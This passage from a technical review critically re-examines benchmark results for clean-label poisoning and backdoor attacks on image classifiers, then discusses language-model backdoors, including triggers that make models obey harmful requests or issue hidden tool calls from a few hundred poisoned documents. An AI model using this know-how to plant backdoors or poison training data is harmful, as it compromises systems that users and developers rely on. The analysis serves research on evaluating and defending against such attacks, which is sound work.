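Using several networks raised the black-box success rate of Feature Collision from 17% to 69% and that of Convex Polytope from 5% to 37%. Feature Collision's white-box rate fell by 14 points, presumably because its poisons had to work against more networks within the same pixel limit.

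The gray-box results make it unclear what the 69% measures. Knowing the victim's design should help an attacker, and it did when the poisons were made with one network, with success rates of 27% for gray-box and 17% for black-box. When they were made with several networks, black-box attacks succeeded more often. The same reversal appears for both attacks with 50 and 100 poisons, where the black-box rates are close to the white-box ones. The paper does not name the networks in the attacker's set. If the set included the networks used as black-box victims, that would explain the reversal, but those victims would not have been black-box for this attacker. The gray-box rates may be a better guide to how much the method helps against a network the attacker does not have. Using several networks raised them by 11 points for Feature Collision and 9 for Convex Polytope, both a little less than twice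 the standard error. Geiping and colleagues likewise describe the gain from several networks in their own attack as "modest, but stable".

Using 250 poisons is also extreme. All of an attack's base images come from one class, and the victim has only 250 images of each class, so the attacker controls every example of that class. With 50 poisons, using several networks raised Feature Collision's black-box success rate from 7% to 19.5%. Schwarzschild and colleagues already call 25 poisons a large budget in realistic settings. With that many, the first version of the paper reports a rise from 3.5% to 6% for Feature Collision and from 4.5% to 12.5% for Convex Polytope.

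The table also reverses the ranking in the 2019 paper, where Convex Polytope beat Feature Collision with five poisons. With 250, Feature Collision is far ahead in every column, possibly because it places every additional poison near the target, while extra poisons add little to Convex Polytope once the target touches the polytope. Comparisons of the two attacks therefore need to state the number of poisons.

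### Transfer learning on separate data

In ordinary transfer learning, the feature extractor is pre-trained on a different dataset from the victim's. This pre-training helps when the victim has little data. With 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, the benchmark's ResNet-18 reaches 59.7% accuracy when trained from scratch and 80.4% with an extractor pre-trained on CIFAR-100.

The original attacks were tested on a different kind of victim. In the Feature Collision setup that the benchmark copied, the victim pre-trained a network on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned it on the same images with the poisons added. Schwarzschild and colleagues say this amounts to letting the attacker alter the training set only for the last few epochs. They write that the pre-training and fine-tuning data also overlapped for Convex Polytope and Hidden-Trigger Backdoor, which is true of their rebuilt setups but not of the original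 Convex Polytope experiment. Even in that experiment, both sets of images came from the same ten classes, so the feature extractor had already learned to separate the classes that the last layer had to distinguish.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the usual kind of transfer learning by pre-training ResNet-18 extractors on CIFAR-100 and having the victim learn CIFAR-10. The attacker made the poisons using the same extractors, so the attack was still white-box. The table compares the results with the baselines and with the earlier test on ResNet-18 victims.

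| Attack | Baseline | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 only | ResNet-18, pre-trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 92% | 4% | 16% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 88% | 100% |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 86% | 80% | 2% |
| Hidden-Trigger Backdoor | 69% | 18% | 25% |

The benchmark paper draws opposite conclusions from this test in the same paragraph. It says that the attacks "actually perform better" with real transfer learning, and then that every attack except Convex Polytope does worse. The two statements fit different comparisons. Three of the four success rates fell from their baselines, but those three baselines used other networks, so the test changed the network as well as the data. Compared with the ResNet-18 victims in the middle column, Feature Collision's success rate rose from 4% to 16%, more than chance would normally produce, and Hidden-Trigger Backdoor's rose by 7 points,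 which could be chance. The switch to ResNet-18 therefore seems to account for most of the drop in these two attacks, and there is no sign that separate data made them weaker.

Clean-Label Backdoor is the only attack that clearly did worse here than on the earlier ResNet-18 victims. Its 2% success rate is about the level expected without poisons. Its baseline victim is trained from scratch, so the network can learn the trigger as a new feature. When the extractor is already fixed, the last layer can only use the features it provides, and an extractor pre-trained on clean CIFAR-100 images was not trained to respond to a small patch in one corner. Overlapping data has little to do with the drop.

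Convex Polytope's rise from 88% to 100% is less certain than it looks, because the accidental replication of its baseline had already reached 100% without CIFAR-100. The main question is therefore why separate data did not hurt the attack.

The augmentation results suggest that Convex Polytope does better when the extractor is worse at separating the victim's classes. The attack succeeded in 12% of trials on CIFAR-10 extractors pre-trained with crops and flips, which had about 95% accuracy, and in 88% of trials on those pre-trained without them, which had about 87%. With an extractor pre-trained on CIFAR-100, accuracy is about 80%, and probably lower when the last layer is trained on only 500 images. If ships and frogs have similar feature vectors, a small change to a few ship images is enough to surround a frog's feature vector with theirs. The listed CIFAR-100 extractors were all pre-trained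 with crops and flips, so augmentation during pre-training does not by itself stop the attack.

The three results differ in several ways, so they cannot prove this explanation. A poorly matched extractor also does not ensure success. Convex Polytope scored only 33% with the same kind of extractor under the benchmark's common protocol, which has a much smaller perturbation limit and trains the last layer with SGD on five times as many images.

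### Why a collision needs a fixed extractor

In all the tests so far on the three feature-based attacks, the victim started from a trained extractor. Training from scratch removes it. To see why this matters, take a victim with two classes whose last layer gives an image the score

$$s(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)+b,$$

where a positive score means "frog". The poison $x_p$ has the label "frog", and the attacker wants the airplane $x_t$ to get that label too. The two scores differ by

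$$s(x_t)-s(x_p)=w\cdot\big(\phi(x_t)-\phi(x_p)\big)\ \ge\ -\|w\|\,d_\phi .$$

The target is therefore certain to have a positive score if

$$d_\phi<\frac{s(x_p)}{\|w\|}.$$

The right side is the poison's margin, its distance from the decision boundary.

If the extractor is frozen, $d_\phi$ is a constant that the attacker has already made small. Training can change only $w$ and $b$, so a boundary that fits the poison's label with enough margin must also put the target on the frog side. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the poison at $(1,3)$ and the target at $(1.2,\,3)$ are 0.2 apart, and the poison's margin is 1.41, so the condition holds easily.

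If the victim trains every layer from random weights, the attack fails in these steps:

1. The attacker computes a perturbation that makes a frog picture collide with the airplane in one trained extractor. Shafahi and colleagues describe such a perturbation as exploiting imperfections in that extractor's early layers.
2. The victim's extractor starts with random weights. It does not share those imperfections, so the perturbation has no special meaning for it. The poison is simply a slightly altered frog.
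3. Thousands of clean frogs teach the network which features indicate a frog. The poison has most of those features too, so the network can fit its label without treating it as a special case.
4. If the poison does lie close to airplanes at some point, its loss is high. The gradient then changes the early layers as well as the boundary, and moves the poison's vector towards the other frogs.
5. Nothing moves the target in the same direction. It is not in the training set, and it resembles the airplanes that are.

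Suppose that the poison ends up at $(-2,0)$ with the ordinary frogs, and the target stays at $(1.2,\,3)$. The distance $d_\phi$ is now

$$\sqrt{3.2^2+3^2}\approx4.4,$$

while the poison's margin is 2, so the condition no longer holds. The theorem behind Convex Polytope remains true as well, but it does not apply if the victim's training moves the poisons to where they no longer surround the target.

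When Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned the network, attacks with 50 poisons often succeeded, but the decision boundary moved by only fractions of a degree. The attacks worked by moving the target in feature space instead. They became unreliable when the researchers left out the watermark, the variety of base images or the optimization. These results therefore do not show that a collision alone survives retraining of the extractor.

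In a cleaner comparison, from the first version of the benchmark paper, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the white-box attacks with 250 poisons against victims that kept the extractor frozen and victims that fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning lowered the success rate from 93% to 32% for Feature Collision and from 49% to 15% for Convex Polytope. Even the victims that fine-tuned the extractor started with the attacker's own copy, which a victim who trains from scratch does not have.

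Some attackers try to plan for an extractor that changes during training. Zhu and colleagues extended Convex Polytope to several depths of the network, reasoning that a classifier using only the early layers generalizes worse, so the target is more likely to fall outside its own class there. *MetaPoison* (2020), whose attack simulates some of the victim's training steps, reports the first successful clean-label poisoning of deep networks trained from scratch. The gradient-matching attack of Geiping and colleagues accounts for the weights of every layer. Clean-label poisons can thus work without a fixed extractor, but the attacker has to aim for something other than a collision in a fixed extractor's feature space.

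### Whether training from scratch is a fair test

One could object that an attack built for transfer learning should not be judged on victim models that train from scratch. Aghakhani and colleagues note that training from scratch is a much harder setting for their transfer-learning attack, Bullseye Polytope. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* also sorts attacks by which of the two kinds of training they target.

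The objection is sound if a paper claims only that its attack works on transfer learning. A low score for training from scratch doesn't refute that claim or mean that the original result failed to reproduce. The benchmark reports the two kinds of training separately, so readers can ignore the column that doesn't apply. Clean-Label Backdoor was built for training from scratch, so its failure in transfer learning doesn't refute its original result either.

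Shafahi and colleagues describe an attacker who leaves poisoned images on the web and waits for someone's software to collect them. Zhu and colleagues add that poisons spread this way could compromise more than one victim. This attacker cannot control how the people who download the images train their models. If most of them train from scratch, success rates against the few who reuse a known feature extractor overstate the danger to the rest. If the attacker knows that a particular company fine-tunes a public network, the transfer-learning score is the relevant one for that company.

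The objection also does not affect the other results. Feature Collision's success rate fell from 92% to 4% against victims that started from a pre-trained network, the setting it was designed for. The success rates of Convex Polytope and Hidden-Trigger Backdoor dropped in black-box tests that trained only the last layer. Bullseye Polytope, though built for transfer learning, succeeded in 44% of trials against victims trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, so the steps above describe only what usually happens to a collision.

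## Equalising the perturbation limit, the trigger and the target image

The tests so far changed how the victim trains, but the original papers also differ in what they allow the attacker to do. One attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16 steps out of 255, and another by up to 25. One backdoor patch covered 9 pixels, and another 64. An attack that is allowed larger changes should succeed more often, so a gap between two published rates may come from these limits rather than the method.

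*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) shows how large this effect can be. It proposes a backdoor whose trigger is a pattern added to the image within a perturbation limit, and compares it with other such triggers at two limits:

| Trigger | Success at 16/255 | Success at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 16% | 98% |
| Shortcut noise | 33% | 91% |
| Adversarial noise | 44% | 84% |
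| Universal adversarial noise | 63% | 93% |
| Proposed trigger | 91% | 99% |

At a perturbation limit of 16/255, the proposed trigger beats random noise by 75 points, and random noise is the worst of the five triggers. At 32/255, the gap is 1 point and random noise is second best. Triggers should therefore be compared at the same limit, and even then the ranking may hold only for the limit tested.

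### A common limit of 8/255

Schwarzschild and colleagues re-ran their four baselines with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They took this value from research on evasion attacks, which alter images at test time instead of during training.

| Attack | Limit in the baseline | Baseline | Limit of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | Penalty only, plus 30% watermark | 92% | 7% |
| Convex Polytope | 25.5/255 | 88% | 80% |
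| Clean-Label Backdoor | 16/255 | 86% | 10% |
| Hidden-Trigger Backdoor | 16/255 | 69% | 59% |

They conclude that "the effectiveness of every attack is significantly diminished", but the results support this only for Feature Collision and Clean-Label Backdoor. Convex Polytope's success rate fell by 8 points, with a standard error of 5, and two similar runs at the original limit had differed by 12 points. Hidden-Trigger Backdoor's success rate fell by 10 points, with a standard error of about 7.

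Convex Polytope probably holds up because its attacker has the victim's own frozen extractor, so small pixel changes are enough to surround the target. Aghakhani and colleagues found that raising the limit eventually stops helping Bullseye Polytope too, even though their attacker had only substitute networks. Success rates changed little above a limit of 0.05, or about 13/255, and were 40.43%, 42.5% and 39.7% at the three largest limits tested. They attribute this to some targets lying so close to their own class that larger changes to the poisons cannot draw them away.

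Clean-Label Backdoor works by making images hard to classify from their content, and Turner and colleagues found that larger perturbations made it more successful. Halving the limit leaves more usable content in each poisoned image, so the network is less likely to learn the trigger.

The lower limit may also have weakened the trigger. Schwarzschild and colleagues' definition of the attack applies the limit to the image with the patch on it, but their description of the baseline applies it only to the perturbation underneath. If the limit covers both, no pixel of the patch can differ from the original image by more than 8 steps. The faintest trigger Turner and colleagues tried had a strength of 16. Their fainter triggers failed with 75 poisons. With 300 poisons, the success rate rose as the strength increased from 16 to 64, then stayed roughly constant up to full visibility. A tester could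 separate the two effects by lowering the limit on the perturbation while keeping the trigger at its original strength.

### Why Feature Collision loses the most

The original Feature Collision attack has only a penalty, so the limit of 8/255 is a new restriction and not just a tighter one. The 30% watermark in the baseline version changes each pixel value by 0.3 times the difference between the target and the base image. To stay within 8 steps, that difference must satisfy

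$$0.3\,|x_t-x_b|\le 8,\qquad\text{so}\qquad |x_t-x_b|\le 26.7 .$$

The limit of $8/255$ weakens the 30% watermark wherever the two images differ by more than 26 steps out of 255. Where one image is black and the other white, the watermark's opacity falls to $8/255$, or about 3%. Schwarzschild and colleagues enforce the limit by clipping the image after every optimization step, so the watermark could not stay at full strength.

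This attack needs the watermark because the victim retrains every layer, and Shafahi and colleagues found that even lowering its opacity to 20% reduced success. The remaining 7% success rate is slightly more than a model trained without poisons would be likely to produce. The victim's network misclassifies 26% of clean images, so it would give any particular wrong label about 2.9% of the time if its errors were spread evenly. At that rate, 100 trials would produce seven or more apparent successes only about 3% of the time.

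Some feature collision attacks still work under a tight perturbation limit. In the dog-and-fish experiment, the attack kept its 100% success rate with a limit of 2/255. The victim left the feature extractor frozen, so the attacker needed no watermark. The images were also much larger than those in CIFAR-10, which gave the attacker more pixels to change.

The effect of image size is easy to calculate. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) converts a per-pixel limit into the largest straight-line distance it allows across a whole image, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. For a CIFAR-10 image and a limit of 8/255, this is

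$$\sqrt{3\cdot32\cdot32\cdot(8/255)^2}\approx1.74 .$$

For an image of 299 by 299 pixels, the standard input size of InceptionV3, a limit of 2/255 gives

$$\sqrt{3\cdot299\cdot299\cdot(2/255)^2}\approx4.06 .$$

The limit that looks four times stricter therefore allows more than twice the total change. A shared per-pixel limit constrains attacks equally only if their images are the same size.

A per-pixel limit is also hard to compare with a limit on total distance. The original limit for Clean-Label Backdoor, a distance of 300 on the 0-to-255 scale, is 1.18 on the 0-to-1 scale used here. A per-pixel limit of 8/255 allows a larger total distance but stops the attacker from concentrating the change in a few pixels.

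*Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* reports that attacks limited to a total distance of 3.48 often succeed less than attacks limited to the equivalent per-pixel change, 16/255. This happens even though the total-distance limit gives the attacker strictly more options, since every image within 16/255 of the original is also within a distance of 3.48. The likely cause is that the optimization fails to find the best poisons. Setting equivalent limits therefore does not guarantee that the attacks are equally well optimized.

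Some attacks also make changes that a pixel limit does not cover. *MetaPoison* allows additive changes of up to 8/255 plus colour shifts of up to 0.04, so another attack limited to 8/255 alone has less freedom. In a test on a single bird image, though, *MetaPoison* still had a notable effect with limits of 2/255 and 0.02.

### Two baselines for Hidden-Trigger Backdoor

Schwarzschild and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the 59% for Hidden-Trigger Backdoor. They write that the attack's result does not change from its baseline because the baseline already used a limit of 8/255. But their table lists a drop of 10 points, and elsewhere they describe the baseline as having a limit of 16/255.

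Readers can look for such errors without re-running anything. The appendix gives each result together with its difference from the baseline, so subtracting the difference from the success rate should always recover the same number:

| Test of Hidden-Trigger Backdoor | Success rate | Reported difference | Implied baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, crops and flips | 11% | −58 | 69% |
| ResNet-18 victim | 18% | −51 | 69% |
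| Limit of 8/255 | 59% | −10 | 69% |
| Pre-trained on CIFAR-100 | 25% | −44 | 69% |
| Black-box victim | 2% | −67 | 69% |
| Different trigger pattern | 51% | −8 | 59% |

The last row does not fit. For the other three attacks, the same subtraction gives 92%, 88% and 86% every time. The row for 8/255 passes this check, but its problem is visible only by comparing the sentence above the table with the description of the baseline.

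The researchers may have first run the baseline at a limit of 8/255 and got 59%, then re-run it at 16/255 and got 69%, updating most of the tables but missing one table and one sentence. That would explain all of these discrepancies. The 10-point drop would then reflect a real comparison between the two limits, though chance could still have produced it.

The uncertainty matters most for the test with a different trigger pattern. A fall from 59% to 51% is about the size of its standard error, while a fall from 69% to 51% is more than two and a half times its standard error.

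### The size and pattern of the trigger

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both backdoor attacks with three patch sizes, measured in pixels:

| Attack | 3 by 3 | 5 by 5 | 8 by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 86% (baseline) | 97% | 100% |
| Hidden-Trigger Backdoor | 20% | 33% | 69% (baseline; possibly 59%) |

In the baseline tests, Clean-Label Backdoor's success rate is 17 points higher than the other attack's. The lead grows to 66 points when both attacks use 3-by-3 patches, so the baseline lead was small mostly because the other attack used a larger patch. These results still do not show that Clean-Label Backdoor is the better method, because the two victims use different networks and train different layers.

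Hidden-Trigger Backdoor probably needs a large patch because its poisons copy the feature vectors of triggered source images. A small patch should change those vectors only slightly, so the poisons end up close to ordinary source images. The training set contains 5,000 correctly labelled source images and only 800 poisons, so the last layer is likely to keep assigning that region to the source class. Clean-Label Backdoor avoids this problem because the victim model can learn a new feature for even a small patch.

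Schwarzschild and colleagues also swapped the two attacks' trigger patterns while keeping each attack's original patch size. Hidden-Trigger Backdoor succeeded in 51% of trials with the pattern from Clean-Label Backdoor. When Clean-Label Backdoor used the other attack's pattern, shrunk to 3 by 3 pixels, its success rate fell from 86% to 2%, about the rate expected without poisons.

They do not explain this collapse. If the perturbation limit also covers the patch, clipping could be the cause. The usual trigger for Clean-Label Backdoor is black and white. A white pixel almost always brightens the picture underneath and a black one darkens it, so even after clipping, the patch shifts each position in the same direction in almost every poison. A medium-coloured patch would brighten dark pictures and darken bright ones, so its effect after clipping would differ between poisons and the network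 would have no constant pattern to learn. A run without clipping on the patch would test this explanation.

Although the trigger's pattern matters a lot, it is fairer to fix only the size and let each attack use its best pattern, as the benchmark's common protocol does by allowing any 5-by-5 patch. Attackers choose their own triggers, and imposing one pattern on every attack would favour whichever attack it suited.

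### A mirrored target

In a triggerless attack on a physical object, such as a particular car, the victim's camera will take a picture the attacker has never seen. Schwarzschild and colleagues could not take new photographs of the objects in CIFAR-10, so they made the poisons for the original target image, then flipped that image left to right before testing the victim model on it.

| Attack | Original target | Flipped target |
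|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 92% | 7% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 40% |

The attacks therefore depend heavily on details of the target image that are unrelated to what the object is. The victims' networks were trained without flipped images, so they may give an airplane and its mirror image quite different feature vectors. Flipping may reduce Feature Collision's success rate more because its watermark copies the target pixel by pixel, and the copy no longer lines up with the flipped target. In Convex Polytope, the last layer mislabels a whole region around the poisons, and some flipped targets apparently still fall inside it. The two baselines also differ in network and in which layers the victim trains, so the gap between 7% and 40% need not come from the attacks themselves.

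Schwarzschild and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound on what the attacks would achieve with heavily changed images of the same object. A flip is a mild change in some ways, since it keeps the lighting, the background and the distance to the camera, which can all differ in a new photograph. If an attacker has only one picture of a car and can't control how the car will later be photographed, a 92% success rate on that picture is a poor guide to whether the attack will work on a new one.

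But the flip does not give a strict upper bound, because it moves every off-centre detail to the opposite side. A second photograph from nearly the same position would keep those details in place. For a network trained without flips, that photograph might be much closer to the original than the mirror image is, so the attack might succeed more than 7% or 40% of the time. A network trained with flips learns to treat mirror images alike, so flipping the target would reveal little about how well the attack works with a new angle or different light.

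An attacker who expects a new photograph of the object could also make poisons from several pictures of it. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that triggerless attacks could be designed to target a collection of images, but their flip test covers only poisons made for a single image. A more direct test would use several real photographs of each object, make the poisons from some of them and measure success on the rest.

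## Changing the size of the training set

Papers usually state an attacker's budget as a share of the training data, such as 1%. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the same share gives the same success rate in small and large training sets. They kept 1% of the images poisoned while enlarging the set from 500 CIFAR-10 images to all 50,000, so the number of poisons rose from 5 to 500. They left the rest of each attack's baseline setup unchanged.

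| Attack | 5 of 500 | 50 of 5,000 | 100 of 10,000 | 200 of 20,000 | 300 of 30,000 | 400 of 40,000 | 500 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 46% | 63% | 72% | 76% | 72% | 80% | 78% |
| Convex Polytope | 100% | 88% | 82% | 76% | 55% | 43% | 26% |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 6% | 10% | 4% | 4% | 30% | 68% | 92% |
| Hidden-Trigger Backdoor | 26% | 50% | 55% | 56% | 59% | 62% | 53% |

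From the smallest training set to the largest, Convex Polytope lost three quarters of its effect, while the other three attacks became stronger. Each change is more than three times its standard error. Judging by the error margins, each figure is based on about 50 trials, or 100 for Hidden-Trigger Backdoor.

Clean-Label Backdoor had little or no effect with up to 200 poisons, but its success rate rose steeply beyond that. Hidden-Trigger Backdoor improved early and stayed roughly level from 100 poisons onward. Of the two triggerless attacks, Convex Polytope ranked far ahead of Feature Collision with 500 training images but behind it with 50,000.

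### The same test in a common setting

The four baselines use different networks and train different layers, so Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the test with the same setup for all four attacks. They used white-box transfer learning with a frozen ResNet-18 feature extractor pre-trained on CIFAR-100, and limited perturbations to 8/255.

| Attack | 5 of 500 | 10 of 1,000 | 25 of 2,500 | 50 of 5,000 | 100 of 10,000 | 250 of 25,000 | 500 of 50,000 |
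|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 2.3% | 14% | 22% | 10% | 23% | 14% | 18% |
| Convex Polytope | 19% | 29% | 33% | 19% | 19% | 2% | 4% |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 1% | 2% | 5% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Hidden-Trigger Backdoor | 1% | 6% | 10% | 4% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

No success rate exceeded 33%, and the four attacks followed no common trend. Convex Polytope's success rate was again lowest on the largest sets, which makes its decline the best-supported result of the two experiments. Feature Collision varied between 10% and 23% on sets of 1,000 or more images, with no clear trend. Clean-Label Backdoor stayed close to the rate expected without poisons, so this test cannot show how it responds to more data.

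### Poisons, clean images and training steps

Both experiments multiplied the poisons and the clean images by 100 together, so neither can separate their effects. But the earlier white-box tests, with up to 250 poisons, used the common setting's fixed set of 2,500 images. Comparing those results with the ones above shows how well a fixed number of poisons works when the victim has more clean data.

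| Attack | Poisons | Success in 2,500 images | Success in a larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 50 | 23% | 10% (5,000 images) |
| Feature Collision | 100 | 59% | 23% (10,000 images) |
| Feature Collision | 250 | 93% | 14% (25,000 images) |
| Convex Polytope | 50 | 24% | 19% (5,000 images) |
| Convex Polytope | 100 | 38% | 19% (10,000 images) |
| Convex Polytope | 250 | 49% | 2% (25,000 images) |

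Adding clean training data clearly weakened both attacks. The comparison with 250 poisons exaggerates the effect, because they leave the smaller training set with no clean images of the base class. With 100 poisons, that set still has 150 clean images of the class, and success rates fell by 36 and 19 points, with each drop at least three times its standard error.

Feature Collision behaved differently in its original setup, where the victim retrains every layer. With 50 poisons, it succeeded in 63% of trials on 5,000 images and 92% in its baseline, which used 50,000 images. With 500 poisons in 50,000 images, it succeeded in only 78%. The larger number of poisons therefore probably doesn't explain why this attack did better on the larger set.

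A possible explanation is the number of training steps. If the victim always trains for 20 epochs in batches of 128, it takes about 80 steps on 500 images and 7,820 on 50,000. Adam moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so at a learning rate of about 0.000016, each weight can move by about 0.001 in 80 steps and 0.12 in 7,820. The attack works by changing the network during fine-tuning, and 80 steps this small may often be too few. A tester could check this conjecture by training every victim for the same number of steps.

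Convex Polytope's success rate probably declines for a different reason. A ResNet-18 feature vector has 512 entries, so a last layer can usually fit any labels on 500 images, including the poisons' labels, but not on 50,000. A larger training set also has more clean images of the target's class near the target, and fitting those images may leave some poisons misclassified.

Adding poisons may not offset the decline on larger training sets. Aghakhani and colleagues measured how evenly Convex Polytope spreads its weights over five poisons. The average entropy was about 1.70 bits out of a maximum of 2.32, equivalent to about three equally weighted poisons. Some poisons therefore contribute little, but the researchers did not test whether this causes the decline.

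For Hidden-Trigger Backdoor, more poisons should help the attack because they cover more of the region where images with the trigger lie. Saha and colleagues tested this on pairs of ImageNet classes by adding 50 to 400 poisons to 800 clean images of the class the attacker wanted predicted, and the attack worked best with 400. In the 1% experiment, the number of clean source images also grew, which may be why the gains stopped.

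Clean-Label Backdoor trains its victim from scratch, and a network trained on 500 images learns few useful features. The number of poisons also matters but cannot be the whole explanation. In the original paper, 75 poisons among 50,000 images were enough for the attack to work on half the classes, while 200 among 20,000 had almost no effect in the re-run. The two tests used different perturbations, so they do not show how much of the difference in results came from the size of the training set.

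### How many poisons an attacker could place

All of these tests assume that the attacker can poison 1% of the training set. To see whether that is realistic, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source for each name supplied between 5 results (for "frog") and 14 (for "dog"), and the five largest together supplied between 20 and 36.

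An attacker who controls one source could therefore alter perhaps a tenth of one class. In a dataset with ten equal classes, that is 1% of all images, the share used in the experiments above. In a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, such as ImageNet, it is

$$\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{1000}=0.0001=0.01\% .$$

ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, so the attacker would control about 128 images. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that poisoning research studies much larger shares of the training data than 0.01%.

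The count is a rough guide because it covers only the first 100 results from one search engine, and a source that supplies 9 of those may not supply 90 of the first 1,000. An attacker could also post images on several sites, or target a dataset that developers build from user uploads. The calculation gives only the share an attacker might reach, and whether 0.01% is enough depends on the attack.

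### A nearly constant number in language models

The strongest evidence that a tiny share can be enough comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights), and larger models received more text, at about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and each combination had three runs.

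The attack was a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

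The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share fell by a factor of about 22 with no clear loss of effect.

In this experiment the models grew along with the data, and larger models may learn more from each example. That could hide some of the effect of diluting the poison with clean text. Souly and colleagues avoided this problem in their fine-tuning experiments by keeping the model the same. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and varied the amount of other training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Across this range, the success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

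*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar threshold from 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. The backdoor made the model issue hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisons reached a 90% success rate, even when poisons made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000 poisons. Clean-Label Backdoor's jump between 200 and 500 poisons looks similar, but its clean data grew at the same time.

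The threshold of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour and was measured before the later training that turns the model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command. With 2,500 documents, the backdoor's success rate after this later training was only 1.4%.

Image models can also be vulnerable when poisons make up a very small share of the training data. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked models that learn to match images with captions. When they added three copies of a target image with false captions to 3 million examples, the model misclassified the target as intended 40% of the time. With 15 copies among 15 million examples, the same 0.0001% share, the rate was 20%. These were not clean-label attacks, since the captions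 were false and the target itself was in the training set. They therefore provide little evidence about whether 128 clean-label poisons would work on ImageNet.

### Why a small share can be enough

A simplified calculation shows how the size of the training set can drop out. Suppose that $P$ of $N$ training examples are poisons, the batch size is $B$ and the learning rate is $\eta$. Consider a weight that affects the output only when the trigger is present. Clean examples have no effect on it, while each poison contributes a gradient of size $g$. An average step then moves the weight by $\eta gP/N$, and an epoch has $N/B$ steps, so the total movement per epoch is

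$$\frac{N}{B}\cdot\eta\,g\,\frac{P}{N}=\frac{\eta\,g\,P}{B}.$$

For a fixed number of poisons, a larger training set makes poisons rarer in each batch but adds proportionally more batches per epoch, so the model trains on the same number of poisons per epoch whatever the training set size $N$. The clean data also does not train the model to ignore the trigger.

A triggerless attack faces more resistance, because clean images that resemble the target teach the model its correct label. If a fraction $r$ of the training set does this, each with a gradient of size $c$ in the opposite direction, the total becomes

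$$\frac{\eta}{B}\,(gP-crN).$$

The second term grows with the dataset, so the fraction of the data that is poisoned matters again. This is consistent with clean data weakening Feature Collision and Convex Polytope when the feature extractor was frozen.

The calculation leaves out many factors. For example, gradients shrink as the model learns, and later clean batches can overwrite a backdoor. It also treats poisons as equally useful however they are spread over batches, but Souly and colleagues found that attacks needed more poisons when each batch contained many of them. They suggest that an attack succeeds only after the model takes a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data, though they have not tested this directly.

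This hypothesis would also fit the rise in Clean-Label Backdoor's success rate. With 100 epochs and batches of 128, a victim model trained on 500 images, 5 of them poisoned, takes about 300 training steps that include a poison. With 500 poisons among 50,000 images, it takes about 28,000 such steps.

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label "7". When they put the patch on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned, the model classified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 clean, correctly labeled images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training set raised this rate to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 clean images of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

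Every run had the same number of training steps, so longer training was not the cause. Without the clean digits, the model could link the label "7" either to the shapes of the digits 0 to 4 or to the patch. The clean digits ruled out the shapes, which left the patch. This explanation does not directly apply to Clean-Label Backdoor, whose poisons have correct labels, because clean images of the same class still support the link between content and label.

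### What the theory predicts

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated how strong a trigger must be when only a share $p$ of one class is poisoned. Their model is a single artificial neuron that separates two bell-shaped clouds of data. The poisons have wrong labels, and $\alpha$ is the size of the change that the trigger makes to an input. For small $p$, the strength needed for a given success rate follows

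$$\alpha\propto p^{-1/2}\ \text{with frozen features},\qquad \alpha\propto p^{-1/4}\ \text{with learned features}.$$

A model that learns its own features can develop a detector for the trigger, so a weaker trigger is enough. If the poisoned share of the training set falls by a factor of 22, as it did between the smallest and largest models tested by Souly and colleagues, the trigger must be about 4.7 times as strong with frozen features but only 2.2 times as strong with learned ones.

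Seddik and Seddik offer this to explain why the number of poisons needed is nearly constant. It explains only part of that result, because the required trigger strength still rises in their theory, while Souly and colleagues did not need a stronger trigger for larger models. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so it predicts no change when the poisoned share stays at 1%. The large changes in the image experiments must come from factors it omits, such as the limited number of examples and training steps.

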